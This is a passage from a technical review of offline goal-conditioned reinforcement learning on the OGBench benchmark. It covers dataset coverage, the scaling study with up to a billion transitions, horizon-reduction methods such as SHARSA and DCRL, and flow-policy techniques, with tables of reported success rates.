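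The smallest example has two buttons side by side. Pressing either one flips both, so the two presses have the same effect and the rank is 1. Starting with both lights off, the robot can turn both on but not just one, so it can reach only two of the four patterns. The same calculation gives the 4×4 grid a rank of 12, so 4,096 of its patterns are reachable. The other three grids have full rank.

The calculation proves that the required presses exist, and the data-collecting script shows that the arm can make them. Neither depends on the dataset, so the conclusion would be the same if OGBench had published ten transitions instead of five million.

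An agent trained online leaves the same gap. The designers trained walking controllers for the ant and humanoid by trial and error, using soft actor-critic with frequent rewards. Training took 400,000 steps for the ant and 40 million for the humanoid. These controllers then walked through the mazes to produce the datasets, so the robots can evidently cover the routes.

The number of online training steps is not a good estimate of how much offline data a task needs. The humanoid's controller needed 40 million steps because it started out unable to walk, and most of its early experience was of falling over. The offline dataset for the medium maze has only two million transitions, all from a robot that already walks well, and HIQL succeeds there 89% of the time. The ant's online training, by contrast, took fewer steps than the one million transitions in its dataset. The online controller also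 had a simpler task, since it only had to follow a given direction, while the offline policy must find its way through the maze as well.

### Why more data cannot replace coverage

Calibration uses an easier version of a task to estimate how much data the hard version needs. This works only if transitions recorded in the hard version are as useful as those recorded in the easy one. Collecting both datasets with the same script makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the giant ant maze has two datasets of one million transitions, both collected with the same walking controller. The best success rate is 65% on the dataset of long walks across the maze, but 2% on the dataset of walks of at most four cells, where a full route can take up to eight walks.

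Park and colleagues tested the effect of the recordings more directly by generating new data for one cube and for the 3×3 puzzle, varying only the strength of the random noise added to the script's actions. Removing the noise caused the fall in success from 99% to 6% with a single cube. This is the easiest manipulation task in the benchmark, but a designer who had collected only noiseless data might have concluded that it needed far more than a million transitions.

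Even a hundred times as many perfect grasps would probably not have helped much, because they would add new cube positions but no examples of recovering from errors. A noisy script makes small errors and then corrects them, so its data includes such examples.

More noise can help on one version of a task and hurt on the next. OGBench provides a standard and a noisier dataset of the same size for each cube task. With one cube, the best success rate from exact positions is 68% on the standard data and 99% on the noisier data. With two cubes, it is 40% and 23%. Calibrating on one cube would therefore wrongly suggest that noisy recordings are also more efficient for two. The cause of the reversal is unclear because the datasets differ in more than the amount of noise. The standard script follows a plan made in advance, with smoothly drifting errors, while the noisier script reacts at every step.

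In 2025, Park and colleagues returned to these tasks with much larger datasets, of up to a billion transitions, and considered coverage separately from quantity. To test coverage, they trained algorithms on the same environments with fewer objects, using two cubes as a check on a new eight-cube task and the 4×4 puzzle as a check on the larger grids. The algorithms reached near-perfect success on these easier versions, so the group concluded that the scripts' recordings cover what a near-optimal policy needs.

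This is still an argument from easier versions of the task, and it relies on a selected set of goals. For the two-cube check, Park and colleagues left out the goal of swapping the cubes because they found that it requires a policy to go well beyond the recorded behavior. As in rotating three cubes, the arm must first put one aside. So even with two cubes, the scripts don't adequately cover one of the five original goals, and arrangements that require putting a cube aside become more common as cubes are added.

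The OGBench repository offers a dataset of 100 million transitions for the eight-cube task, which has no default dataset. If the designers had kept adding two million transitions per cube, as they did from two cubes to four, the dataset would have had 13 million.

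## 2025: testing the hardest tasks with up to a billion transitions

The most direct way to test whether a dataset is too small is to collect a much larger one and train again. This is rarely practical with human demonstrations, but OGBench's scripts can run for as long as needed. In 2025, Park and colleagues used them to generate a billion transitions for each of four tasks, then tested whether existing algorithms could solve the tasks with that much data.

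### The design

The four tasks were a new eight-cube task, the 4×5 and 4×6 button puzzles, and the giant humanoid maze. The group knew of no offline algorithm that scored above zero on most of the goals in any of them with OGBench's original data. They trained every algorithm on datasets of one million, ten million, 100 million and a billion transitions. OGBench's standard datasets for the puzzles and the maze contain three to five million.

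Park and colleagues removed difficulties that had little to do with making long sequences of decisions. The policies received exact positions instead of camera images. Goals specified only what mattered for success, so the cube tasks gave the positions of the cubes but not the pose of the arm. The researchers also dropped goals that might require behavior far from anything in the recordings. An algorithm that fails on these simplified tasks will probably fail on the original ones too, but one that succeeds might still fail on the originals.

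They started with four standard methods: IQL, CRL, flow behavioral cloning (flow BC) and SAC+BC. Flow BC imitates the recorded actions with the same kind of generative model that FQL uses. SAC+BC combines soft actor-critic with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, much like TD3+BC.

The group trained each method four times on each dataset, for five million steps with 1,024 transitions per step. Training therefore used each transition about five times in the largest dataset and about 5,000 times in the smallest. Each final score is the average of three evaluations, each with 15 attempts at each of five goals, for a total of 900 attempts over the four runs. The group tuned each method separately for each task, always on the billion-transition data.

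### More data, same score

The table gives the best final success rate among the four standard methods.

| Task | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4×5 puzzle | 17% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| 4×6 puzzle | 9% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Giant humanoid maze | 40% | 84% | 76% | 69% |

No standard method solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and every method scored zero on eight cubes at every dataset size. On the puzzles, success rates leveled off at or just below 20%, the score for solving one of the five goals. With ten million transitions, IQL solved the first 4×5 pattern 99% of the time, but it never solved the other four, even with a billion.

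Results were better on the humanoid maze because of CRL. The apparent decline in CRL's score after ten million transitions is hard to interpret because the standard deviation across its four runs was 38 points with a billion transitions. The other three methods ended at 6%, 14% and 33%. CRL reached 40% with only a million transitions, whereas the best score at OGBench's release was 12% with four million. CRL was already among the reference algorithms then, so the low score probably had more to do with the setup, perhaps including how the policy received its goals, than with a shortage of data.

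### Nine attempted repairs

A flat curve could also mean that the networks were too small or the training too short. Park and colleagues tested both possibilities on the full billion transitions, mainly with SAC+BC, the best of the four methods on the easier versions of the tasks.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger networks, up to 591 million parameters | Some gains, sometimes losses, no mastery of the tasks |
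| Transformers instead of simple networks | Gains on some tasks |
| A more expressive policy (FQL) | No improvement |
| Ten value networks instead of two | Nearly identical scores |
| Weight decay, which keeps network weights small | Gain on the humanoid maze only |
| Lower learning rates | No substantial gain |
| Different update rates for the target network | No substantial gain |
| Larger batches | Gain on the humanoid maze only |
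| 25 million training steps instead of five million | Significant gain on the humanoid maze only |

The largest network was 35 times the default size and took eight days to train. The group acknowledges that a still larger one with a lower learning rate might do better, but trying it would have taken more computing than they could manage. They count a method as unscalable if it needs an impractical amount of computing, so their negative result is as much about how much computing the methods need as about whether they can solve the tasks at all. They also mostly changed one thing at a time, so combinations of the nine repairs remain largely untested.

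### The argument from two cubes

The other possible explanation was the script that generated the data. If its recordings lacked something essential, a billion transitions would lack it too. Park and colleagues addressed this with their near-perfect scores on two cubes and the 4×4 puzzle, using data from the same script. Those scores also showed that their implementations of the algorithms worked.

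The inference is weak for eight cubes. If a table again has 100 spots and cubes don't stack, two cubes have 9,900 possible arrangements. A billion transitions contain about ten million moves, or roughly 1,000 per arrangement. Eight cubes have about 7.5 quadrillion arrangements, so the recordings can include at most one in 750 million of them. Success with two cubes shows that the script records enough grasping, lifting and placing, but it is little evidence of whether a network can plan from unseen arrangements, because with two cubes there are hardly any.

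An eight-cube task takes more steps than a two-cube task and also has vastly more possible arrangements, so comparing the two can't show whether a method fails because of the long horizon or because it generalizes poorly. The group's evidence that the horizon is the cause comes from other experiments.

### How errors accumulate

Most of these algorithms use temporal-difference (TD) learning, which applies the Bellman equation to train each value estimate toward a target that contains another estimate. Any error in that second estimate passes to the state before it, where training adds a new error. Seohong Park contrasts this with language models in the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*. Language models train on the word that came next, so their targets carry no such error.

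Small errors matter on long tasks. The four hard tasks use a discount factor of 0.999, and the longest humanoid route takes about 3,000 steps, so the true value at its start is about 0.05. If every update overestimates by 0.0001, the errors add up to about 0.095 at the start of the route, nearly twice the true value.

To test for this effect in isolation, Park and colleagues built a toy problem called combination-lock. It has H states in a fixed random order, and each state has two actions. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the wrong one sends it back to the first. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the last state, and there is no discounting, so a state's true value is minus the number of steps remaining. The agent has to memorize the correct action for every state.

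With 512 states, the right action in the first state is worth −511 and the wrong one −512, so an error of more than one step in their relative values can reverse the choice. The estimates are also least accurate there, because errors accumulate with distance from the end of the lock. Near the end, the two actions differ by hundreds of steps, so the policy can tolerate larger errors.

The group trained two versions of DQN on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. One updates each value from the next state, and the other from the state 64 steps later. Each version learned from the kind of data that suited it best, with full coverage of the lock. For the 64-step version, the data consisted of runs of 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones.

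As the locks grew, the one-step version's success rate fell sooner than the 64-step version's. Its estimates matched their targets about as well, but they were much further from the true values, and this error grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

The lock shows that errors do accumulate in practice. But its random order removes every regularity that a network could exploit, so it can't establish that accumulated errors are what stops a robot arm from arranging cubes. The group supported that claim by shortening the chain of updates on the real benchmark tasks.

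### Updating from many steps ahead

The simplest way to shorten the chain is an n-step return, which adds up the recorded rewards over n steps before relying on an estimate:

$$Q(s_0,a_0) \leftarrow r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a')$$

Here a′ is the action that the current policy would take in the state reached after n steps. In the plus-shaped maze, the reward at C takes six one-step updates to reach A, but only two with n = 3. Park and colleagues used n = 50 for the cubes and the humanoid and n = 25 for the puzzles. With n = 50, a 3,000-step route involves about 60 chained estimates instead of 3,000.

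The drawback is that the update uses the recorded actions without checking whether better ones were available. Every recorded walk from A in the little maze goes to D. With n = 3, the update for A stops at junction B and gives the correct value of 0.59. With n = 6, it runs all the way to D and gives A a value of 0.31, as if the only way to C were to visit D first. The method therefore works well only if the recordings are nearly optimal over stretches of n steps, which Park and colleagues acknowledge. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further with a theoretical argument that shortening the horizon can make the best policy impossible to identify, and describes three ways this can happen.

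### SHARSA, step by step

Distant goals also make the policy harder to learn. Even with perfect values, the policy has to learn which action to take next for every combination of state and distant goal, and in a maze that depends on the whole layout. A hierarchical policy, like HIQL's, makes this easier by first picking a subgoal, a state to reach n steps from now.

The group combined this with n-step values in a method called SHARSA. The name stands for state, high-level action, reward, state, high-level action, where a "high-level action" is a subgoal. It works as follows:

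1. Train a subgoal policy by imitation. Given a state and a final goal, it generates states that the recordings reached n steps later.
2. Train an action policy by imitation. Given a state and a subgoal, it generates the recorded action that led there.
3. Learn the value of each subgoal from n-step returns.
4. When the policy runs, generate 32 candidate subgoals, keep the one with the highest value, and let the action policy head for it.

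The values in step 3 follow this rule, where w is the state that the recording reached after n steps and g is the final goal:

$$Q(s_0,w,g) \leftarrow \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_i + \gamma^n V(s_n,g)$$

V(s, g) is the average of Q over the subgoals that the recordings reached from s, so it gives the value of the recorded behavior rather than the best behavior. The SARSA algorithm that scored zero on single-goal AntMaze in the group's 2024 study also learns this kind of value. On these four tasks, replacing SARSA with IQL's optimistic values gave no improvement. The selection in step 4 already makes the policy better than the recorded behavior.

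Choosing among samples also avoids a problem with DDPG+BC, the best policy extraction method in the 2024 study. DDPG+BC adjusts an action slightly in the direction that raises its value, but a puzzle subgoal includes buttons that are either on or off, so a small change to them is meaningless. When Park and colleagues tried gradient-based extraction for subgoals, scores fell, especially on the puzzles.

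Double SHARSA also uses this kind of selection one level down, to choose actions. It generates 32 candidates, estimates how quickly each would lead to the subgoal, and takes the best.

### Results with shorter horizons

These are the final scores with a billion transitions. HIQL picks subgoals but updates its values one step at a time.

| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 4×5 puzzle | 4×6 puzzle | Humanoid maze |
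|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | Nothing | 0% | 16% | 16% | 33% |
| n-step SAC+BC | Value updates | 0% | 71% | 36% | 91% |
| Flow BC | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Hierarchical flow BC | Policy | 27% | 5% | 4% | 26% |
| HIQL | Policy | 22% | 10% | 10% | 72% |
| SHARSA | Both | 21% | 96% | 71% | 51% |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 16% | 98% | 72% | 74% |

The first two rows are the cleanest test of the accumulation hypothesis because they use the same networks and objective except for n. Longer updates raised the score more than fourfold on the 4×5 puzzle and almost threefold in the humanoid maze. Without them, SAC+BC never got above 19% on that puzzle or 36% in the maze at any dataset size. Shortening the chain of value updates clearly helped on three of the four tasks.

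It did not help on the eight-cube task, but subgoals did. Hierarchical flow BC, which learns no values, scored best there with a billion transitions. Plain imitation also learns no values and scored zero, so accumulated value errors can't explain its failure, and the difficulty must lie at least partly in the policy. Park and colleagues list policy complexity as a separate part of the "curse of horizon", but they support this with earlier work rather than a controlled experiment like the combination lock.

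The paper describes SHARSA, counting both versions, as the only method with non-trivial performance on all four tasks, but that depends on the threshold. Elsewhere, the paper uses "non-trivial" to mean scoring above zero on most of the goals. By that rule, double SHARSA passes on eight cubes only because it scored 1% and 3% on two goals, and hierarchical flow BC would also pass on all four tasks. Double SHARSA's main advantage is that it also solves most of both puzzles. No method mastered all four tasks.

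The new methods sometimes scored lower with more data. SHARSA's score on eight cubes fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion, and double SHARSA's score in the humanoid maze fell from 85% with ten million to 74% with a billion.

### Which goals the data can support

If a policy trained only on a dataset reaches a goal reliably, the dataset is sufficient for that goal. This is much stronger evidence than an argument based on easier versions of the task. For 16 of the study's 20 goals across four tasks, at least one method succeeded more than half the time at some data size. These 16 include all five patterns of the 4×5 puzzle and all five humanoid routes.

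The four remaining goals are still ambiguous. Every method scored zero on the fifth pattern of the 4×6 puzzle, whatever the amount of data. Linear algebra guarantees that a solution exists, but nobody has shown that the recordings are enough to learn it. The other three are among the five goals of the eight-cube task. The first goal in that task requires moving only four cubes, and SHARSA reached it 99% of the time with a billion transitions. Two goals require moving all eight, and the best scores on them were 28% and 58%. The last two require stacking, and no method got above 6% on either. The script stacks cubes only at random, so the recordings may contain few examples of the stacks that these goals need.

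*Q-learning is not yet scalable* states that all the tasks were solvable from the datasets. In the study itself, Park and colleagues write more cautiously that it is possible to solve the tasks "or at least achieve non-trivial performance". The evidence supports only this weaker claim for the eight-cube task.

### What this means for the original datasets

The next table shows the best final score of any method, standard or new, at each size.

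| Task | OGBench's standard size | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×5 puzzle | 3 million | 17% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| 4×6 puzzle | 5 million | 9% | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Giant humanoid maze | 4 million | 53% | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Eight cubes | None | 0% | 16% | 36% | 27% |

Ten million transitions were enough to solve the 4×5 puzzle, and using a billion improved results very little. OGBench had estimated three million by calibrating dataset size on the smaller grids, which looks like the right order of magnitude. The estimate assumed that a network could learn what a button does and apply the rule to patterns absent from the data. At about 100 transitions per press, ten million transitions contain 100,000 presses, so they can include at most about a tenth of the million possible patterns. Double SHARSA still solved each of the five test patterns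 between 88% and 100% of the time, which is good support for the assumption.

It is unclear from the study whether the published three million transitions would be enough, because the success rate rises from almost zero to almost 100% between one and ten million. For the 4×6 puzzle, the published five million is closer to the ten million that gave 61% success, but the same doubt applies. In the humanoid maze, even one million transitions gave a 53% success rate, so there is little reason to suspect that the published four million is far too small.

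The scores at one million transitions may also understate what the algorithms can do with that much data, because the group chose the settings for a dataset 1,000 times larger. On the smallest 4×6 dataset, IQL solved the first pattern 42% of the time and the second 22% after one million training steps, but only 2% and 0% after five million. This looks like overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples and handles new situations worse. Shorter training or smaller networks might get better results from the original datasets.

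The simplified goals make comparison even harder, because a method that solves the 4×5 puzzle with them from ten million transitions might not do so under OGBench's original rules. The study also didn't include the original three- and four-cube tasks.

### Is the horizon the whole explanation?

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, confirm only part of the diagnosis. Their method, DCRL, first learns the values of short stretches of a recorded trajectory and then joins neighboring stretches into longer ones, so the number of chained estimates grows only with the logarithm of the distance. On a combination lock with 2,048 states, 64-step learning chains 31 estimates and DCRL chains five. When Jeon and Lee repeated the lock experiment, the errors of 64-step learning grew rapidly with the length of the lock, while DCRL's barely grew.

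This supports the view that n-step returns only postpone the problem. They shorten the chain by a constant factor, so the problem reappears when the lock is 64 times as long. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* acknowledges that most current methods of shortening the horizon, including hierarchical ones, have the same limitation.

DCRL scored 93% in the giant humanoid maze with a billion transitions, compared with 42% for SHARSA. On eight cubes, DCRL scored 5%, SHARSA scored 15%, and every other method scored zero. The cube tasks have shorter horizons than the humanoid maze, so Jeon and Lee conclude that the difficulty of the cubes "does not stem solely from horizon length". They do not settle when a hierarchy of subgoals helps. Several of their scores for standard methods are identical to those Park and colleagues report after one million training steps, a fifth of the full training. This probably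 explains why HIQL scores zero on eight cubes in their table and 22% in the earlier study.

The number of possible arrangements is the obvious alternative explanation. A method can pick a good subgoal only if its values are right for the current arrangement, and with eight cubes almost every arrangement is new. Nobody has yet separated this effect from that of task length, for example by lengthening a two-cube task while keeping the number of arrangements fixed. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025), whose method assigns values to whole sequences of actions, reports a best score of 34% on eight cubes with a billion transitions, roughly what SHARSA had already achieved with a tenth of the data.

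The 2025 study left out model-based methods, which learn a simulator from the data and train on sequences it generates. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues) found the same kind of trade-off in these methods. Longer generated sequences reduce the errors from chained value estimates but amplify the simulator's mistakes. To address this, the paper uses a simulator that predicts the result of several actions at once.

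### The call to measure scaling

Park and colleagues end by asking researchers to evaluate offline algorithms on harder tasks and much larger datasets, and to report how scores change with the amount of data. Most papers test at one size, usually between one and five million transitions, and success at that size doesn't guarantee success with 1,000 times as much data.

The paper's results show that which method does better can depend on dataset size. On the 4×5 puzzle, SAC+BC scored 17% and double SHARSA scored zero with a million transitions, but with ten million they scored 19% and 97%. In the humanoid maze, n-step SAC+BC scored 1% and CRL scored 40% with a million transitions, but with 100 million n-step SAC+BC led by 91% to 76%. Testing only on the smallest dataset would have favored the wrong method both times, although some of the reversal may come from tuning everything on the largest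 one.

The group released the tasks, datasets and code to make such tests easier, but a single run still takes up to three days on one A5000 graphics card, compared with two to five hours for OGBench's reference algorithms. Testing one new method on four tasks at four dataset sizes, with four runs each, takes 64 runs, or up to 192 days on one card.

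## 2025 and 2026: which unsolved tasks have been solved

OGBench named four tasks as unsolved: the giant humanoid maze, three cubes, the 4×5 button puzzle and the hardest drawing task. The four-cube task and the 4×6 puzzle also had very low scores at release. None of the 2025 and 2026 papers compared below solves any of these six tasks with the data that OGBench published, if solving a task means succeeding on most of its five goals. With larger datasets, researchers have solved some version of the humanoid maze, the three-cube task and both puzzles.

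Most of the newer papers use OGBench's single-task versions, but the scores published with the benchmark are for one goal-conditioned policy that has to reach all five goals. Part of any gain may therefore come from the change of version.

### Scores on the original data

Two 2026 papers test these tasks on the unmodified datasets. Tarasov and Katzschmann ran their method, ReBRAC-v2, on the single-task versions of all but the drawing tasks. *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal-conditioned versions, but the only unsolved tasks it tests are the cube tasks. Other papers may report higher scores.

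| Task | Transitions | Release score | Best later score | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 4 million | 12% | 39% | Single-task | Tarasov and Katzschmann |
| Three cubes | 3 million | 4% | 17% | Goal-conditioned | Zemtsov and colleagues |
| 4×5 puzzle | 3 million | 14% | 20% | Single-task | Tarasov and Katzschmann |
| Hard drawing | 5 million | Named as unsolved | No attempt in these papers | | |
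| Four cubes | 5 million | 0% | 3% | Goal-conditioned | Zemtsov and colleagues |
| 4×6 puzzle | 5 million | 12% | 6% | Single-task | Tarasov and Katzschmann |

Scores on the puzzle tasks have barely changed. The 4×5 score rose from 14% to 20% because ReBRAC-v2 solves the first pattern every time, up from 71% for the reference algorithms, but it never solves the other four. On the noisier 4×5 data, the score is 19%, the same as at release. On the 4×6 grid, ReBRAC-v2 solves the first pattern 25% of the time and the second 3%, and its overall score is below the release score.

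The humanoid maze looks much better in the scores for individual routes, which are 81%, 0%, 20%, 74% and 18%. The last score is a mean of 17.6% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 35.2 points, which is possible only if one run reached the goal 88% of the time and the other four never did. The spread on the third route likewise implies that at least one run had a success rate of about 78% or higher. The published four million transitions are therefore enough to learn at least four of the five routes. On three of those routes, the main problem is that training often fails to find a policy the data can support.

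The gain on three cubes comes from a better way of comparing actions. Zemtsov and colleagues' method, DAF, represents each state and each goal as a list of 256 numbers and uses their dot product as the value. The value therefore rises fastest when the state's list changes in the direction of the goal's list. DAF trains a network to predict how each action changes the state's list, and prefers actions that move it in that direction.

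This matters for cubes because the arm has to reach a cube before it can carry it. In a one-cube test, DAF's directions near the cube pointed to the cube, while those of a strong hierarchical method pointed to the cube's goal position. DAF also reaches 23% on the noisier three-cube data. The four-cube task remains almost unsolved, at 3%.

### Scores on larger datasets

Several groups have moved to bigger datasets. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* uses the first ten million transitions of OGBench's 100-million-transition dataset for the three-cube task and all 100 million for the four-cube task. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) uses ten million transitions for all five open tasks other than drawing. The last column of the next table shows the best goal-conditioned scores from 2025 and 2026, which come from the experiments with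 up to a billion transitions and use simplified goals.

| Task | Best single-task score | Method and data | Source | Best goal-conditioned score, simplified goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 46% | DTD(λ), 10 million | Chung and colleagues | 93% (DCRL, 1 billion) |
| Three cubes | 72% | SQAM, 10 million | *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* | Not tested |
| 4×5 puzzle | 17% | Geometric horizon model, 10 million | Chung and colleagues | 98% (double SHARSA, 1 billion) |
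| Four cubes | 54% | SQAM, 100 million | *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* | Not tested |
| 4×6 puzzle | 11% | Universal horizon model, 10 million | Chung and colleagues | 72% (double SHARSA, 1 billion) |

SQAM's average of 72% across the five goals of the three-cube task means that it scores above 50% on at least three of them, so it solves the task in this form. The 54% average on four cubes is too low to guarantee this, since two perfect scores and three poor ones could also average 54%.

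The two puzzle columns differ widely. With ten million transitions, double SHARSA reached 97% on the 4×5 puzzle in its goal-conditioned form, while no single-task method that Chung and colleagues tested got past 17% with the same amount of data. This is probably partly because a goal-conditioned policy trains on thousands of target patterns and has to learn what each button does, whereas a single-task policy trains on just one pattern. Goal-conditioned training might therefore be easier for the puzzles, even though the policy has to do more. The methods and goal definitions also differ, and no experiment separates these causes.

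### Were the original datasets too small?

Researchers have moved to datasets of 10 and 100 million transitions, which suggests they doubt that the original ones are large enough. The three-cube score is 72% on ten million transitions and at best 17% on the original three million. At about 100 transitions per move, the larger dataset has roughly 100,000 recorded moves instead of 30,000, so it covers many more arrangements of the cubes.

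The comparison still doesn't show that three million transitions is too few, because nobody has run the same method on both dataset sizes. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* uses wider networks on its larger datasets, with 1,024 units per layer instead of 512, and trains a policy for one goal at a time. ReBRAC-v2's score of 0.4% on the original three-cube data is also weak evidence, since the method scores only 8% on two cubes, where other methods do well with the same million transitions. The larger datasets were chosen partly by precedent, as *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* says that it follows the dataset choices of an earlier paper by the same group.

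Weaker methods scored poorly even with more data. With ten million transitions on three cubes, FQL scored 7%, and a method that learns from multi-step recorded returns scored 1%. With 100 million transitions on four cubes, FQL scored 9%.

The giant ant maze is the clearest example of how a task can seem to need more data than it does. ReBRAC-v2 scores 75% on the single-task version with the million transitions that OGBench released, while SQAM scores 62% with ten million. FQL scores 9% with a million transitions in Tarasov and Katzschmann's comparison and 2% with ten million in the SQAM comparison. The settings differ between the papers, but a reader who saw only the results on ten million transitions might have concluded that the maze needed the extra data.

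OGBench sized the datasets for its harder tasks by extrapolating from easier versions that were themselves largely unsolved at release. With the original million transitions, the best single-task scores are now 81% on two cubes, from the adjoint-matching method TRQAM, and 78% on the 4×4 puzzle, from the method in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*. A million transitions were therefore enough for both easier versions, which makes the extrapolation more credible but doesn't show that three or five million is enough for the harder ones.

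Testing this directly would take little compute by the standards of this field. The larger three-cube release comes in files of a million transitions, so researchers could train SQAM on the first three files, then on ten, and compare the scores. If SQAM scored about as well with three million transitions, the original estimate would be right. If its score dropped sharply, the estimate would be too low for SQAM, though a more efficient method might still succeed.

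### Flow policies and action chunks

Two changes to the policy account for much of the recent progress on OGBench. The first is to represent the policy as a flow. Suppose the robot in the plus-shaped maze moves freely in two dimensions, so that north at junction B is (0, 1) and south is (0, −1). The recordings contain both moves equally often. A policy that can output only a single bell-shaped distribution centers it on their average, (0, 0), and the robot stands still.

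A flow policy starts from a random point and moves it to an action in about ten small steps, following a learned velocity. To train it, researchers draw a random point x₀ and a recorded action x₁, pick a point on the line between them, and teach the network to output the direction x₁ − x₀ there. After training, some starting points end near north and others near south.

The difficulty comes when the policy has to improve on the recordings. The learned value function, or critic, scores only the final action, so its signal has to travel back through all ten steps, which is expensive and unstable. FQL avoids this by training a second policy that produces an action in one step:

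$$\mathcal{L} = -Q\big(s,\pi(s,z)\big) + \alpha\,\big\|\pi(s,z) - \text{flow}(s,z)\big\|^2$$

Here z is the random starting point. The first term raises the estimated value, and the second keeps the one-step policy's output close to the flow's output from the same point. FQL averages 44% on the 50 OGBench tasks that most papers use, compared with 31% for ReBRAC, the older method that keeps the policy close to recorded actions. None of those 50 tasks is on the unsolved list.

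The second change is action chunking, which the method Q-chunking applies to value learning. The policy outputs several actions at once, such as the next five, and carries them all out before looking at the state again. The critic scores the whole sequence, so each update covers five steps:

$$Q(s_0,a_{0:4}) \leftarrow \sum_{i=0}^{4}\gamma^i r_i + \gamma^5 Q(s_5,a_{5:9})$$

This shortens the chain of estimates fivefold without the main fault of n-step returns. In the little maze, a six-action chunk from A gets the same value as a six-step return, 0.31, which is now correct because the chunk includes the walk to D. But a chunk can join recordings only at its ends. With three-action chunks, the robot can turn north at B, but no recorded six-action chunk goes from A to C.

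Chunks appear to help with the robot arm. FQL scores 29% on two cubes without them and 44% with chunks of five, on the same million transitions, though the two papers also differ in other settings. Chunks are not enough for the harder tasks, since the FQL that scored 7% on three cubes also used them. Tarasov and Katzschmann tried adding chunking and n-step returns to ReBRAC-v2, and neither improved it. Their final method keeps ordinary one-step updates and still scores 72% on the large humanoid maze, so long routes don't always require a shorter chain of updates.

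### Adjoint matching

Adjoint matching improves the flow itself instead of training a second policy. It takes the critic's gradient at the final action, the direction in which a small change would raise the value, and passes it back through the original flow one step at a time. This gives each step its own target direction, and training adjusts the velocity at that step towards it.

Errors in the critic limit how hard one can push. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, analyze a policy that multiplies the probability of each action by e raised to β times its estimated value, where β sets the strength of the push. If the estimates are off by at most ε, the resulting policy can differ from the correct one by up to

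$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{2\beta\varepsilon}-1\right)$$

in total variation, which measures how much probability lies on different actions and runs from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 for β = 1 and 0.86 for β = 10. A weak push hardly improves the policy, but a strong one can ruin it. The researchers saw this on Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where success with an earlier adjoint-matching method fell from over 80% to near zero.

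Dong and colleagues' method, TRQAM, sets a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from the original flow. It measures this distance at each update, strengthening the pull back towards the original if the policy exceeds the limit and weakening it if the policy stays well inside. TRQAM averages 68% over 50 OGBench tasks, compared with 46% for the strongest earlier method in their tests.

SQAM, from the same group, drops the backward pass altogether. Instead, it multiplies the critic's gradient at the final action by the flow time, which runs from 0 at the random starting point to 1 at the final action. This works because, averaged over many states, each coordinate of the flow mostly affects itself, so passing the gradient back mainly rescales it.

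The simplified update alone does badly on cubes. It depends directly on the critic's estimate for an action that may be absent from the data, so SQAM adds a penalty:

$$c\,\big(Q(s,a_\pi) - Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\big)$$

The penalty lowers the value of the policy's own action relative to the recorded one, much as CQL does. It raised scores sharply on the three- and four-cube tasks and did little in the mazes. The two alternatives modeled on IQL and ReBRAC, which never directly lower the critic's value at the policy's action, barely helped.

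| Task and data | FQL | TRQAM | SQAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes, 1 million | 44% | 81% | 58% |
| Three cubes, 10 million | 7% | 50% | 72% |
| Four cubes, 100 million | 9% | 19% | 54% |
| 4×4 puzzle, 10 million | 9% | 99% | 85% |
| Giant ant maze, 10 million | 2% | 41% | 62% |

These results complicate the 2024 findings that policy extraction is the bottleneck. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* suggests that for flow policies the critic may be the weak point, since a rough policy update worked well once the researchers changed how they trained the critic. But the penalty lowered SQAM's score on two cubes, where the researchers switched it off.

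### Universal horizon models

Chung and colleagues' method uses models that predict future states instead of relying on recorded sequences. A geometric horizon model directly predicts a state at a random future time, which avoids the compounding errors of a step-by-step simulator. However, its output doesn't include how far ahead that state is, and it also has to learn to predict very distant states.

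A universal horizon model takes a number of steps n as input and generates a state that the current policy might reach after exactly n steps. It learns one-step predictions from the recorded next states. To predict n + 1 steps ahead of a state, it uses its own n-step prediction from the following state as the training target. The method gradually increases the typical number of steps during training because the long predictions are poor at first.

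To update a value, the method draws a jump length n and caps it so that rare, very long jumps don't destabilize learning. It then generates the state sₑ at that distance, picks an action aₑ there, and uses the target

$$r + \gamma\big(w_R\,R(s_e,a_e) + w_Q\,Q(s_e,a_e)\big)$$

For the long tasks, the settings give w_R ≈ 8.9 and w_Q ≈ 0.99 for uncapped jumps, so one sampled reward represents about nine steps of reward, and the value of the later state accounts for the rest. If the jump hits the cap, w_R is 0 and w_Q is 1. In the little maze, a recorded walk from A leads to D, but a universal horizon model of a policy that turns north would predict C.

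| Average success | Recorded multi-step returns, DTD(λ) | Geometric horizon model | Universal horizon model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 common tasks | 52% | 48% | 55% |
| 25 tasks with poor or noisy data | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| 25 open tasks, 10 million transitions | 13% | 16% | 22% |

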